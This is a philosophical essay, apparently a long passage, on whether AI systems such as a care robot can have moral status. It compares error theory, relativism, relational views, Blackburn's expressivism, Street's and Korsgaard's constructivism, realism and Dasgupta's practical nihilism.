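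Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They see this as an advantage because disputes about machine consciousness show no sign of ending. They also think that focusing on suffering would undervalue such a machine. Our duties to adult humans go well beyond sparing them pain, and most of these further duties come from abilities that shrimp lack.

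They describe four ways to respond:

- Add sentience to Rawls's requirements, so that machines without it don't qualify.
- Reject Rawls's account because it allows for persons who feel nothing.
- Give artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as human beings.
- Accept artificial persons, but work out afresh what they and human beings would owe to one another.

They tentatively favour accepting artificial persons on new terms. Machines might differ from people in what they need to continue existing, what makes one of them the same individual over time, and why they cooperate. Giving each machine one vote, for example, would be strange if machines could copy themselves before an election.

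Many philosophers will reject the idea. DeGrazia and Millum, for example, would say that a machine that feels nothing has no interests to protect, however well it reasons about justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can point out that such a machine would have aims that other people could frustrate. They disagree about whether frustrating those aims would matter if the machine felt nothing. I find it hard to believe that it would matter as much as frustrating a human being's aims, but that may be because every creature I know of with a view of what is worthwhile can also suffer.

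Dogs have neither moral power, and infants don't have them yet. Since Rawls's standard concerns full membership of a political society, dogs could still have moral status on other grounds, such as their capacity for pain. Rawls included infants by counting capacities that will normally develop. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that if potential is enough to make an embryo a legal person, one might argue the same for AI, which some people expect to become more like us. But an infant will grow up to have these powers herself, while the care robot can at most be replaced one day by a model that has them.

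Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current AI system has the two powers, and they doubt that future systems will have them unless developers deliberately aim for that. To that extent they agree with Bryson that people can choose whether to create machines with a claim on us. But if someone did build a machine with both powers, it would be a person even if its owner kept treating it as equipment.

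## If moral status is constructed, can a claim about it be true or mistaken?

Someone who owned a machine with both of Rawls's moral powers and kept treating it as equipment would seem to be making a mistake. But if moral status is a social construct, it is unclear what they would be mistaken about. People can be wrong about constructs such as money, as when a shopkeeper mistakes a forged banknote for a real one. Moral criticism may require that a whole society can be wrong, though. People who condemn slavery usually think that whole societies were wrong about slaves, and it isn't obvious that a whole society could be wrong about its money.

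### Mistakes about money

A whole society can be wrong about a banknote. Suppose nobody ever detects a forged twenty-dollar bill. Everyone who handles it thinks it is real, but it is still a forgery, because they all accept the rule that real bills come from the Federal Reserve. People can also overlook facts that their own practices create. Third-century Romans, for example, lived through severe inflation without having a theory of it.

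But if everyone accepts the rule that bills from the Federal Reserve are money, they can't all be wrong about the rule. It may be a bad rule, and perhaps gold coins would serve people better, but the bills would still be money.

Moral status could work the same way. Suppose everyone in the nursing home accepts that anything that can suffer matters for its own sake. If the care robot can suffer and nobody has noticed, they are all wrong about the robot, just as everyone is wrong about the forged bill. So even if moral status is a construct, it doesn't follow that it is subjective, and a claim about it could still be true or false.

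Suppose a society accepts a different rule, on which only free citizens matter for their own sakes. A citizen who says that slaves don't matter is applying this rule correctly. An abolitionist who lives there objects to the rule itself, rather than accusing him of a mistake like the shopkeeper's. She thinks the rule is wrong, not just inconvenient as a clumsy currency might be. If moral truth were exactly like truth about money, she would be saying something false. The main positions in metaethics differ greatly on what she can say.

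### Error theory

The best-known error theorist is J. L. Mackie, who set out the view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who make moral claims mean to describe values that exist independently of them and give everyone reasons to act, whatever they want. He argued that there are no such values, because they would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe and people would need a special faculty to detect them. If he is right, "the robot has moral status" is false, and so is "the dog has moral status".

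Deflationists are close to this position because they agree with Mackie that the dog has no moral status beyond people's attitudes and practices. If ordinary speakers mean to ascribe more than that, what they say is false. To defend "the dog has moral status" as true, a deflationist has to show that speakers mean to ascribe only this much, or that their words refer to a human practice without their knowing it, as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew its chemical composition.

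Error theorists think nothing has moral status, so they have to agree with the slaveholder that slaves have none. But this doesn't give the slaveholder permission to keep slaves, because error theorists also deny that anyone has a moral right to own them. They can still hate slavery and fight against it. They think whole societies can be mistaken about moral status, but that a society that ascribes it to everyone is as mistaken as one that ascribes it only to free citizens.

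### Truth for a person or a society

Individual subjectivists think that a claim about moral status reports the speaker's own attitudes. When the owner of the care robot says that it has moral status, she means roughly that she cares about it for its own sake. Her claim is true, and so is the night porter's claim that it has none. They can be wrong only about themselves, as the porter would be if he were fonder of the robot than he realised. A society of slaveholders who denied that their slaves had moral status would be mistaken only if its members misjudged their own feelings. Lewis's idealised version allows for more mistakes, but even it doesn't imply that a clear-sighted sadist is mistaken.

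Cultural relativists appeal to a society's standards instead of the individual's attitudes. The robot has moral status relative to a society if that society's standards imply that it does, so Don and Susan, whose communities treat robots differently, could both be right. A society can still misapply its standards, as the nursing home does if it fails to notice that the robot suffers. But a society can't be wrong about its most basic standards, because there is nothing else for them to match.

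Critics say the relational view leads to relativism or something worse. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs it as the principle that whatever people feel responsible for has moral status. Müller likes nice pencils and expects everyone to treat them with care, so the principle implies that pencils have moral status. Requiring reflection doesn't help, since he might reflect and still want to feel responsible for pencils. Imagining a whole society of pencil-worshippers doesn't help either. Outsiders should respect the worshippers' pencils and customs, but they needn't conclude that pencils matter for their own sakes, just as they wouldn't conclude that red-haired women don't matter because some society thinks so. Müller says that on this view nobody can respond to a robot rightly or wrongly, and there can be no moral progress.

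The philosophers Fabio Tollon and Kiasha Naidoo have more sympathy with the relational view, but they raise the same objection, using their own love of books as the example. Barrow adds the practical worry that if two people have different relationships with the same robot and reach opposite conclusions about it, the relational view doesn't tell anyone which conclusion to act on.

### Coeckelbergh's reply

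In 2023 Coeckelbergh conceded that the performative view may involve cultural relativism, but not individual relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, repeat his main argument that once a society has established that something has moral status, this is a social fact that individuals can't change by believing or wanting something else. Language also limits what people can say. Coeckelbergh's example is someone who claims today that some human beings have no moral status at all. Most people would ignore the claim because it no longer makes sense to them.

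This is a good answer to the example of one man and his pencils. Müller overstates his case when he says that nobody could respond wrongly, because someone who defied a well-established social fact would be wrong by the standards of that society. But the answer doesn't help with the society of pencil-worshippers, and it makes the problem worse in a society that accepts slavery. There, the slaves' lack of status is the social fact, and the abolitionist's words make little sense to her neighbours. The same is true of someone who speaks up for animals in a society that regards them as machines. Coeckelbergh concedes in passing that what most people believe is not necessarily right, but he needs to explain what else could make them wrong.

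He has never thought people should accept whatever their society does. In an earlier paper, *Towards a social-relational approach*, he says people can and must critically evaluate differences between societies. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also hope the relational view will help people criticise colonial and patriarchal power and replace domination with mutual recognition. It sounds like they would apply this standard to every society, including those that prefer domination.

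Gunkel and Coeckelbergh now describe their view as a form of ethical pluralism, not relativism in the usual sense. On this view, different cultures interpret and apply shared norms in different ways. For example, two societies might agree that people should honour the dead, although one buries them and the other burns them. Pluralism therefore allows variety but doesn't permit everything. But it depends on shared norms, and Barrow points out that Gunkel rejects any fixed criteria that come before particular relationships. If the shared norms include one against causing needless suffering, then suffering counts everywhere, as most defenders of the property-based view have always said, but if they include none that protects slaves, pluralism doesn't protect slaves either.

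Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also appeal to perspectivism, the idea that people always state truths from a particular position in the world. They think we should take responsibility for these differences in perspective rather than look for a viewpoint outside all perspectives. That may be good advice, but we still need a reason to say that a slaveholder's perspective is worse than a slave's.

### Power and violence

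Tollon and Naidoo try to give such a reason without abandoning the relational view. They draw on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault, who both thought of power as existing between people rather than belonging to one person. On their account, I exercise power over you when I try to control a situation and you could still resist, as an employer does with a worker who could quit. If I take away your ability to resist, the relation becomes one of violence, like that between an owner and a shackled slave.

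Tollon and Naidoo hold that a relation is impermissible if it is violent, grows out of past violence, or might lead to violence. By this standard, slavery is impermissible even in a society where everyone approves of it. They also use the standard to criticise some treatment of robots that feel nothing, such as when a man acts out a rape with a sex robot that signals refusal. They think this is wrong because it copies a violent relation between human beings and may affect how people treat one another.

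The proposal is an improvement because it lets defenders of the relational view criticize an entire society, but it may not escape relativism. If violence is wrong only because our society condemns it, then a society that admires violence is making no mistake. If violence is wrong whatever anyone thinks, then Tollon and Naidoo have accepted a moral truth that doesn't depend on social relations, and a realist would agree with them.

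Tollon and Naidoo also need to say who can be a victim of violence. A nurse who switches off the care robot leaves it unable to resist, and so does a worker who bolts a vending machine to the floor. To explain why neither act is like shackling a slave, they would have to appeal to features of the slave that the machines lack, such as a will or interests of his own. The definition is also too broad because it covers a surgeon who takes away a patient's ability to resist by operating under anaesthetic. The surgeon does nothing wrong if the patient agreed to the operation, so consent has to count as well. Tollon and Naidoo say only that their account may not conclusively provide a basis for moral concern.

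### Blackburn's route to truth

Expressivists avoid making moral truth relative to a society because they think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe them. A man who says "I am in pain" describes his state, while a man who says "ouch" expresses it. According to expressivists, "the dog matters for its own sake" is more like "ouch", because the speaker is expressing concern for the dog rather than reporting that he feels it.

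Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer concluded that moral claims can't be true or false. This makes it hard to understand how people reason about them. Consider this argument:

1. If the dog matters for its own sake, it is wrong to kick it for fun.
2. The dog matters for its own sake.
3. So it is wrong to kick the dog for fun.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone who asserts only the first line expresses no concern for the dog, since even a person who thinks dogs don't matter could accept it. If "the dog matters" expresses concern in the second line but not in the first, its meaning seems to change halfway through the argument, and the conclusion shouldn't follow.

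Simon Blackburn has tried to solve this problem as part of a larger project he calls quasi-realism, which starts from an expressivist theory and tries to justify saying everything that realists say about moral truth, knowledge and error. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he suggested that the first line expresses the speaker's disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely caring about the dog while not minding if someone kicks it for fun. Anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third therefore has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. Critics reply that this looks like hypocrisy, whereas a person who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion is being illogical.

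Blackburn has a simpler account of truth, on which saying "it is true that the dog matters" is just saying that the dog matters, perhaps more emphatically. An expressivist who can say that the dog matters can therefore also say that this is true. He can also say that dogs would matter even if nobody cared about them. Blackburn reads this as a moral claim, though it sounds like a theory about the nature of value. The speaker imagines a world in which nobody cares about dogs, and he objects to kicking them there too.

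Blackburn can therefore deny that people's attitudes *make* it true that the dog matters. If you ask him why the dog matters, he will mention its pain, as most people would. He brings in attitudes only to answer a different question, about what people are doing when they say something matters. On his view, "the robot has moral status" can be true, and someone who thinks suffering is what counts will say it is true only if the robot can suffer, however fond of it its owner is.

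Blackburn can also say that a whole society was wrong about slavery, and that it would still have been wrong if it had persuaded everyone else. He says this from within his own moral outlook, and a defender of slavery could use the same theory of language to call the claim that slaves don't matter true. Blackburn would answer that the defender is wrong, and that nobody judges a moral question from outside every moral outlook. Realists will find this unsatisfying because they think the defender missed a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone feels.

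Admitting that one might be wrong oneself is harder. Blackburn suggests that a person who worries about being wrong is worrying that she would change her mind if she improved, for instance by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. The philosopher Andy Egan objected that this explanation works only for attitudes that such improvement would remove. Suppose the porter's indifference to robots would survive every change that he would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, he then can't make sense of the thought that he is mistaken, although he can easily think it of other people with equally firm attitudes. The account thus guarantees each speaker that his own deepest commitments are correct, which is odd for a theory meant to capture ordinary moral humility.

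### Street and the contingency of what matters

Constructivists agree that morality comes from people who value things, but they try to find truths that follow from valuing itself. In the version that the philosopher Sharon Street popularised, a claim about reasons is true if it follows from the practical point of view, which is that of someone who already takes some things to be worth doing or caring about (summarised in Schwartz and Velasco, 2019).

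Suppose the owner of the care robot thinks that whatever can suffer matters, and that nothing else does. She believes the robot can suffer, but it feels nothing. Given that fact, her values imply that the robot doesn't matter, so she is mistaken when she says it does. Working out what her values imply is slightly different from predicting how she would feel if she knew the facts, because she might go on protecting the robot out of habit even though they imply that it doesn't matter.

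Street explains what follows from someone's values by looking at what it is to value something. Suppose a man says he absolutely must save his dog's life. He knows that the only way to do so is to call a vet, but he sees no reason at all to call one. It is hard to believe that he really thinks he must save the dog. So valuing something brings some standards with it, and people can fail to meet them when they aren't thinking clearly.

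But these standards don't tell anyone what to value. In a passage that Walden quotes, Street says that the content of a person's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". On her view, if someone is indifferent to the suffering of others, and his indifference is coherent, their suffering gives him no reason to act. Street accepts this even for an imaginary, perfectly coherent Caligula whose main aim is to make others suffer, who would have reason to torture people even though others would have reason to stop him.

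Dogs therefore have moral status from the standpoint of most people but not from Caligula's. This refined form of the deflationary view allows more claims to be mistaken than the simple forms do. A society of slaveholders who also believe that all human suffering matters is wrong about slaves by its own standards, even if nobody in it has worked this out, but a society of Caligulas with coherent values would not be wrong.

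Street thinks that such people are extremely unlike us. Human beings share an evolutionary history, so their starting points overlap a good deal. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Street's theory that also stresses the evolutionary pressures behind human morality, and argues that it accounts for values better than realism or Kantian constructivism. A shared history would explain why people often agree, but it would not show that someone who disagreed was mistaken, and it gives no reason to expect that a machine with a different history would share our values.

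### Korsgaard's argument from valuing ourselves

Kantian constructivists think that Street gives up too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theirs the most ambitious kind of constructivism, because they hold that moral obligations bind every rational being. Kant thought this meant that human beings have duties only to human beings. Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures*, starts from his premises and reaches the opposite conclusion about animals. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

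1. Rational beings can pursue an end only if they think it is worth pursuing.
2. The things that people pursue have no value apart from someone's interest in them.
3. So a person who pursues an end treats her own interest in it as enough to make it worth pursuing, and thereby treats herself as someone who matters.
4. What she values in this way includes her good as an animal, such as being free from pain, and not only her power to make rational choices.
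5. Other animals also have a good that they experience and pursue.
6. So she is committed to treating their good as something that matters too.

Korsgaard disagrees with realists at the second step. She thinks humans create value, and she writes that animal nature is an end in itself "because our own legislation makes it so". She uses "legislation" to mean endorsing a principle for everyone, which each person does when they treat something as a reason.

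Kant argued that animals can't place anyone under an obligation, because only rational beings can take part in moral legislation. Korsgaard replies that people who make a law can protect others who had no part in making it. If only men can vote and they pass a law that guarantees free speech to everyone, a woman can hold them to it. Likewise, the laws that people make when they value themselves may cover dogs, even though dogs can't legislate.

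The fourth step invites the objection that people value their animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. Korsgaard answers with a thought experiment that Allan Gibbard suggested to her. You are about to lose your rational nature, but you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. It is hard to believe that anyone would say the choice doesn't matter. If it does matter, then you don't object to torture only because it violates your rational choices.

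Korsgaard thus tries to show that even Caligula has made a mistake. She argues that because he treats his own interests as worth pursuing, he is committed to valuing the interests of other creatures that have a good of their own. Sebo (2019) summarizes her view as the claim that if you value anything at all, you must value all sentient beings as ends. If she is right, a whole society can be wrong about slaves or animals even if its members have never doubted how they treat them, because they committed themselves to valuing these beings whenever they pursued anything.

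### Where Street can resist

The argument probably doesn't apply to Caligula. Street can question the third step, since something can be a condition of everything I value without being valuable for its own sake. A music lover needs oxygen to enjoy music, but needn't care about it except as something to breathe. Korsgaard has a reply, because she thinks that to value a person just is to treat that person's interests as sources of reasons. Someone who treats his own interests this way therefore already values himself, and doesn't have to infer his value from anything else.

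Street can also question the move from valuing oneself to valuing others. Caligula might say that his pain matters because it is *his*. Korsgaard answers that this gives other people no reason to care about his pain. But Caligula may not want to give them one, since he can rely on guards to protect him. To refute him, Korsgaard has to show that anyone who treats something as a reason for himself must also treat it as a claim on everyone, and many philosophers doubt that she can.

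The argument is more effective against ordinary people, because most of them do make claims on others. A slaveholder who protests when someone robs him thinks the thief has a reason to stop, not just that he would prefer to keep his money. He can't easily explain why his interests give strangers reasons to act but a slave's interests don't. If Korsgaard's argument works only for people who make such claims, it still covers nearly everybody, but it no longer shows that valuing alone commits anyone to morality.

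Korsgaard and Street also differ over objectivity. In 2017 the philosopher Jeroen Hopster distinguished two accounts of moral objectivity. A moral truth is objective on the first if it doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and on the second if it holds from every standpoint. Neither Street nor Korsgaard thinks moral truths are independent of all valuing. But Korsgaard thinks "dogs have moral status" holds from the standpoint of every being that values anything, while Street thinks it holds only from some. A deflationist who adopts Korsgaard's theory could therefore say that moral status depends on people but that no group of people can take it away.

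### What has a good of its own?

Korsgaard's theory also implies that the care robot, if it feels nothing, has no good of its own, even though the residents feel affection for it. Rust is bad for a car because it stops the car from doing what it is for, but a car exists to serve people, so the rust is ultimately bad for them. A plant has a good in a deeper sense, because its function is to keep itself alive. An animal has a good in a still deeper sense, because it experiences things as good or bad and acts accordingly. Korsgaard says that an animal matters to itself. A robot that feels nothing has a good only in the sense that a car does.

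Korsgaard was once less sure where moral standing ends. In a footnote to her 2004 lecture, she admitted to being tempted by the thought that people might have duties to plants, and perhaps even to machines. She noted that people wince when something breaks, and that they object to the abuse of precision tools for reasons beyond the cost. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) concludes that people should accord moral standing to all sentient beings. She argues that everything good must be good *for* someone. A mountain can be good for the people who worship it, but nothing can be good for the mountain.

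Her later work also addresses the resident with dementia whom the staff have come to treat as a chore. Korsgaard thinks that moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, not to the collection of abilities someone has at a particular time. The resident is still the same subject now that she can no longer speak. In her 2018 book, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard writes that an animal's fate "matters absolutely, if anything matters at all". The condition in the last clause is important because someone who valued nothing would have no commitment for the argument to work on.

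### Realism and the verdicts

For a realist, the abolitionist who says that slaves matter is saying something that was true before she or anyone else believed it. On Street's definition of realism, which *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) sets out, such truths don't depend on people's attitudes. These attitudes include desires, approval, considered judgements and unreflective tendencies to see one thing as counting in favour of another. On this view, the dog's pain would give people a reason not to hurt it even if none of them had any tendency to see it as a reason.

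Realists can disagree about which things have moral status. They might think it depends on sentience, rationality or life, and a realist who thought that mountains have value for their own sakes could agree with the worshippers. Realists also have to explain how people could know such truths. In her best-known objection, Street argues that natural selection shaped what people care about by favouring whatever helped them leave descendants. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, she argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them.

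The table shows how each position applies to the three cases, assuming that the robot feels nothing and that the owner and most residents, but not the porter, care about it for its own sake. The realist in the last row thinks moral status depends on sentience.

| Position | "The robot has moral status" | "The dog has moral status" | "The mountain has moral status" | Can a whole society be mistaken? |
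|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | False | False | False | Yes, whenever it ascribes moral status to anything |
| Individual subjectivism | True for the owner, false for the porter | True for those who care about the dog for its own sake | True for the worshippers, false for an indifferent hiker | Only if its members misjudge their own attitudes |
| Cultural relativism | True in the home if its standards cover machines that feel nothing | True where a society's standards protect dogs | True for the people who hold it sacred | About how its standards apply, but not about the most basic ones |
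| Expressivism (Blackburn) | False, in the mouth of someone who thinks only sentience counts | True, in the mouth of the same speaker | False, in the mouth of the same speaker | Yes, and a critic says so from within her own outlook |
| Constructivism (Street) | False for an owner who values only what can feel | True for most people, false for a coherent Caligula | True for worshippers whose values still support it once they know the facts | Yes, if its members' own values imply something else |
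| Constructivism (Korsgaard) | False | True for everyone who values anything | False | Yes |
| Realism | False | True | False | Yes |

Korsgaard thinks that people create value and the realist doesn't, but they agree about all three cases and about whether societies can be mistaken. So the deflationary view doesn't by itself imply that the dog's status is up to us, or that the residents have given the robot moral status by being fond of it. Whether those conclusions follow depends on whether valuing brings commitments that no valuer can escape.

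### What reform can mean

On a realist view, a society makes moral progress when its treatment of others comes closer to what they were owed all along. Tollon and Naidoo think this fits the history badly. A realist has to say that slaves in the sixteenth century had full moral status, although the people in power didn't treat them as if they did. Realists will readily say this, because they think that is what was wrong with slavery. Tollon and Naidoo make a stronger point when they add that slavery ended without anyone having to discover that slaves could feel. Slaveholders already knew that whips hurt, so if reformers discovered something, it was that the pain of slaves gave slaveholders a reason to stop. Realists need to explain how people discover such a thing.

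Cultural relativists can make good sense of reformers who appeal to what their society already believes. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. compared the founding documents of the United States to a promissory note on which the country had defaulted. He was asking Americans to honour a standard they had already accepted. But for a relativist, a reformer who rejects her society's deepest standards is like the first readers Singer convinced, and what she says is false until enough people agree with her. If she succeeds, relativists can call the change an improvement only by the society's new standards, since it was a decline by the old ones.

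Street can describe one kind of moral progress as people working out what their own values imply, as many did when they noticed that the suffering of animals resembles their own. But she can't say that people who acquire entirely new values have corrected an error. Korsgaard can say this if the people had already committed themselves to those values. On her view, people who ended slavery or began to treat animals better would have recognised what taking themselves to matter implied about others.

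Expressivists would say that calling a change progress is a way of endorsing it, while subjectivists would say that it reports the speaker's preference for the change. Error theorists deny that any change brings people closer to the moral truth, but they can still point out that people have given up false beliefs about slaves or animals, and be glad of the results.

The positions also differ on whether the fall in Americans' concern for sentient AIs between 2021 and 2026 involved a mistake. If sentience is enough for moral status, a realist and Korsgaard will both say that more Americans were mistaken in 2026 than in 2021. For Street, the answer depends on what else these people value. If they think suffering matters wherever it occurs, but now overlook this because AI frightens them, they have become more mistaken by their own standards. If they care only about the suffering of living things,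 and still would after thinking it through, they have made no mistake about machines.

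## Could moral realism be true and the status of machines still be up to us?

In a November 2020 draft, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that even if some truths about moral status don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they wouldn't settle how to treat machines. People would still have to choose which ethical concepts to live by, and he thinks none of those choices is right or wrong. By 2024 he had turned much of the draft into a paper on what he calls practical nihilism, the more general view that there are no right or wrong answers about what to do, who to be or what to value.

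### Moral status and shmoral status

Suppose it is a fact, whatever anyone thinks, that carbon-based beings have moral status and other beings do not. Then the dog has it, and the care robot, which runs on silicon chips, does not. Dasgupta introduces a second concept, "shmoral status", which applies to silicon-based beings. It is just as much a fact, whatever anyone thinks, that the robot has shmoral status and the dog lacks it.

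Suppose the staff at one nursing home protect whatever has moral status, so they look after the dog and treat the robot as equipment. The staff at another protect whatever has shmoral status, so they apologise to the robot and neglect the dog. The two groups can agree that the dog has moral status and the robot has shmoral status, and differ only in which fact they act on. Neither fact depends on anyone's attitudes, so a realist can't use that independence to explain why people should act on the fact about moral status.

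The example is crude, since few people think carbon matters morally. But we can invent a rival concept for any account of moral status. If moral status belongs to whatever can suffer, the rival might apply to whatever has a face.

Dasgupta also uses the offside rule in football. Roughly, an attacker is offside if he is closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent when a teammate passes to him. Until 1990, an attacker exactly level with that opponent was also offside. Video can show that a referee was wrong about whether a player was offside, but not whether football should use the present rule or the old one. It is a plain fact that a level attacker is onside under the present rule and offside under the old one.

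Dasgupta's argument differs from the deflationary view. A deflationist thinks the dog's moral status consists in people's attitudes and practices, whereas on Dasgupta's argument the dog can have moral status independently of them, and people decide whether to live by that concept. The argument also differs from Bryson's view that people choose the status of machines. On Dasgupta's argument, people choose a concept, and the facts then determine which machines it applies to.

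His argument has three premises:

1. The ethics of AI has to ask which standards to use, and not only what existing standards imply.
2. If reality privileges no standards, then all standards are on a par.
3. Reality privileges no standards.

A standard here is anything people use to decide how to treat things, such as the rule of protecting whatever has moral status. Reality "privileges" a standard if it is the right one to live by regardless of what anyone wants or believes. If all three premises are true, questions in AI ethics have no right or wrong answers, because the answers depend on which standards we choose, and nothing can settle that choice.

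### Asking which concepts to use

The first premise is the easiest to accept. In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2017) starts from the observation that the concepts people use to value and prescribe are products of history, so we could have had others. An abolitionist who objects to the rule that only free citizens matter is already asking which concept to live by. Similarly, the nursing home manager could establish beyond doubt that the robot lacks moral status, as her community uses the term, and still wonder whether the community should use a more inclusive concept.

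A realist can reply that this is just another moral question, and that people ought to live by the concept of moral status because the dog's pain matters. But "ought" has alternatives too. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) considers a similar concept, "ought*", and asks what happens if I know that I ought to do one thing and that I ought* to do something incompatible. The staff of the second nursing home might say, truly, that people ought* to live by shmoral status. If we ask which concepts are right, we can expect to find that ours are, but they can expect to find that theirs are right*.

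Philosophers known as quietists don't think ethics needs a defence from outside. They would say people have reasons to protect the dog, and that asking for more is confused. David Enoch and Tristram McPherson objected in 2011 that people with different standards could say the same about "schmeasons", which favour different acts. Dasgupta argued in 2024 that quietists can't break this symmetry and therefore can't show that ethics is objective. A quietist might answer that nobody deliberates with schmeasons. That seems true of the strange concepts philosophers invent, but slaveholders lived by concepts that most people now reject.

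### What could make one standard privileged?

Realists who reject the third premise have to explain how reality could favour one standard over others. One suggestion is that some concepts fit the structure of the world better than others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. An emerald that a jeweller examines today is both green and grue. But "green" seems to pick out a real similarity between things, while "grue" seems contrived. Perhaps moral status also marks a real division, and shmoral status doesn't.

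Dasgupta challenged this kind of realism in 2018 by arguing that there is no acceptable explanation of why properties like greenness deserve the special value that realists assign to them. A similar doubt arises in ethics. The difference between carbon and silicon is real and useful to chemists, but it is no reason to treat a robot badly. If moral status marks an even deeper division, we can still ask why that division should affect how we treat anyone.

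Realists could say instead that protecting the dog has a special property of rightness, which scientists can't detect. In 2017 Dasgupta developed the familiar objection that such a property would have no authority over us. Calling the property "rightness" doesn't give it authority. People might know that an act has this property and still wonder why they should care.

There may be nothing to explain. In *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, Andrews (2023) answers Dasgupta's 2018 argument by defending an account of normativity that is compatible with realism and doesn't rely on this kind of explanation. A moral realist could likewise say that people should live by a concept that protects whatever feels pain, and that nothing further explains why.

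Explanations have to stop somewhere, and physicists also accept basic laws they can't explain. But a physicist who adopted the wrong laws would eventually predict something false, whereas the staff of the second nursing home needn't believe anything false about who has moral status. So besides the fact that the dog has moral status, the realist needs a further unexplained fact, that moral status is the concept to live by. Dasgupta denies there is such a fact. But many realists will be more confident that living by shmoral status would be wrong than they are of any principle about which facts need explaining.

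### The regress against attitudes

The second premise is that if reality doesn't privilege a standard, nothing else does. The obvious alternative is human attitudes. Most people care about suffering and don't care about silicon, and a constructivist such as Street holds that what people have reason to do follows from what they already value. On this view, the dog's owner should live by a concept that covers the dog because her own values support it.

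Dasgupta argues that this leads to a regress. It goes roughly like this:

1. The constructivist relies on a further standard, which tells people to live by whatever fits their own attitudes.
2. That standard has rivals too, such as living by whatever fits one's grandparents' attitudes.
3. Reality doesn't privilege the constructivist's standard over these rivals, since the second premise is about what follows if reality privileges nothing.
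4. If people's attitudes are supposed to privilege it, then the constructivist is assuming that attitudes can privilege a standard, which is what she had to show.
5. If some further standard is supposed to privilege it, the same question arises about that one.

Street could deny that she relies on a further standard. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as an extra premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise then demands another premise linking the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end. Many philosophers conclude that people have to follow rules of inference without first adding them as premises. Valuing may be similar. An owner who values her dog's life calls the vet when the dog is ill, without first looking up a standard that requires her to act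 on her values.

This explains how the owner's values can guide her without a regress, but it doesn't show that they are better than anyone else's. Street never claimed they were, since she accepts that a Caligula with coherent values has reason to torture people. The regress therefore does limited damage to her view. She and Dasgupta agree that nothing independent of what anyone values favours the owner's values over Caligula's, but they disagree about whether the owner's values give *her* reasons that a rival standard could not.

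Korsgaard has more at stake, because she thinks that valuing anything commits a person to valuing every sentient being. In 2006, Enoch raised an objection like Dasgupta's to this kind of theory. He asked why, even if every agent has these commitments, anyone should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but lacks the commitments. Defenders of the theory reply that nobody can opt out of agency, and that anyone who asks for a reason is already exercising it. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning it.

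### Concepts with the same role

Another reply is that shmoral status could never compete with moral status. Eklund uses "ardent realism" for the view that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. Dasgupta's third premise amounts to denying this view, while Eklund asks what would have to hold for ardent realism to be true.

Eklund's answer concerns what determines the reference of ethical words. A review of his book, also titled *Choosing Normative Concepts*, explains that a concept's "normative role" is roughly what people infer from applying it. The practical "ought", for example, may have the role of settling deliberation and supporting criticism of people who ignore it. Eklund discusses a character called Bad Guy, who has alternative concepts. Suppose one of them has the same role as the concept we use to criticise him, but applies to very different acts. Bad Guy can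 then answer each of our true criticisms with a true criticism in his own terms, and nothing seems to favour our terms over his.

Eklund argues that ardent realism can be true only if this situation is impossible. It would be impossible if any two concepts with the same normative role had to apply to the same things. The word "and" seems to work this way. If people in another country infer "it is raining" from "it is raining ___ it is windy", and otherwise use the missing word just as we use "and", then their word means "and". If "moral status" is similar, and the staff of the second nursing home use "shmoral status" to decide whom to protect and whom to blame for cruelty, then their term refers to moral status, and they are wrong when they say that the dog lacks it.

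This would be a powerful answer, but it is hard to see how the role of "moral status" could determine what the term applies to. The way people use "and" determines when sentences containing it are true. The role of "moral status", however, consists in what people do about the things they apply it to. That role is the same in both nursing homes, and it doesn't determine which things people should apply the term to. The role would also have to pick out something substantial because, as Eklund recognises, a concept that turned out to be empty or wildly indeterminate would be no use to an ardent realist.

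McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that referential normativity does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund's main challenge in another way. To see how referential normativity might fall short, suppose the role of "moral status" makes the term refer to whatever humans would agree to protect after a long discussion. Every community's word would then refer to the same property, but only because of what humans are like, and reality would not favour that property over others.

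Dasgupta could also reply without discussing language. Even if no word with the role of "moral status" could refer to silicon-based beings, such beings would still exist, and people could still protect only them. People couldn't find out whether to do that by learning what their words refer to.

### Is pain bad by its nature?

Someone who burns her hand finds the experience bad without first choosing a concept. Perhaps, then, pain is bad by its nature, and reality privileges at least one standard, on which causing pain counts against an act.

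A defender of Dasgupta's argument can accept that pain is bad by its nature and invent a rival to badness, such as "shmadness", which all experiences of the colour yellow have by their nature. The defender can then say that people still have to choose whether to avoid what is bad or what is shmad. This reply is much less convincing than the parallel claim about moral status. Nobody in severe pain weighs badness against shmadness, and a dog that burns its paw pulls it away, though it presumably has no ethical concepts. The badness of pain therefore looks like a fact that can guide a creature without the help of a standard, if any fact can.

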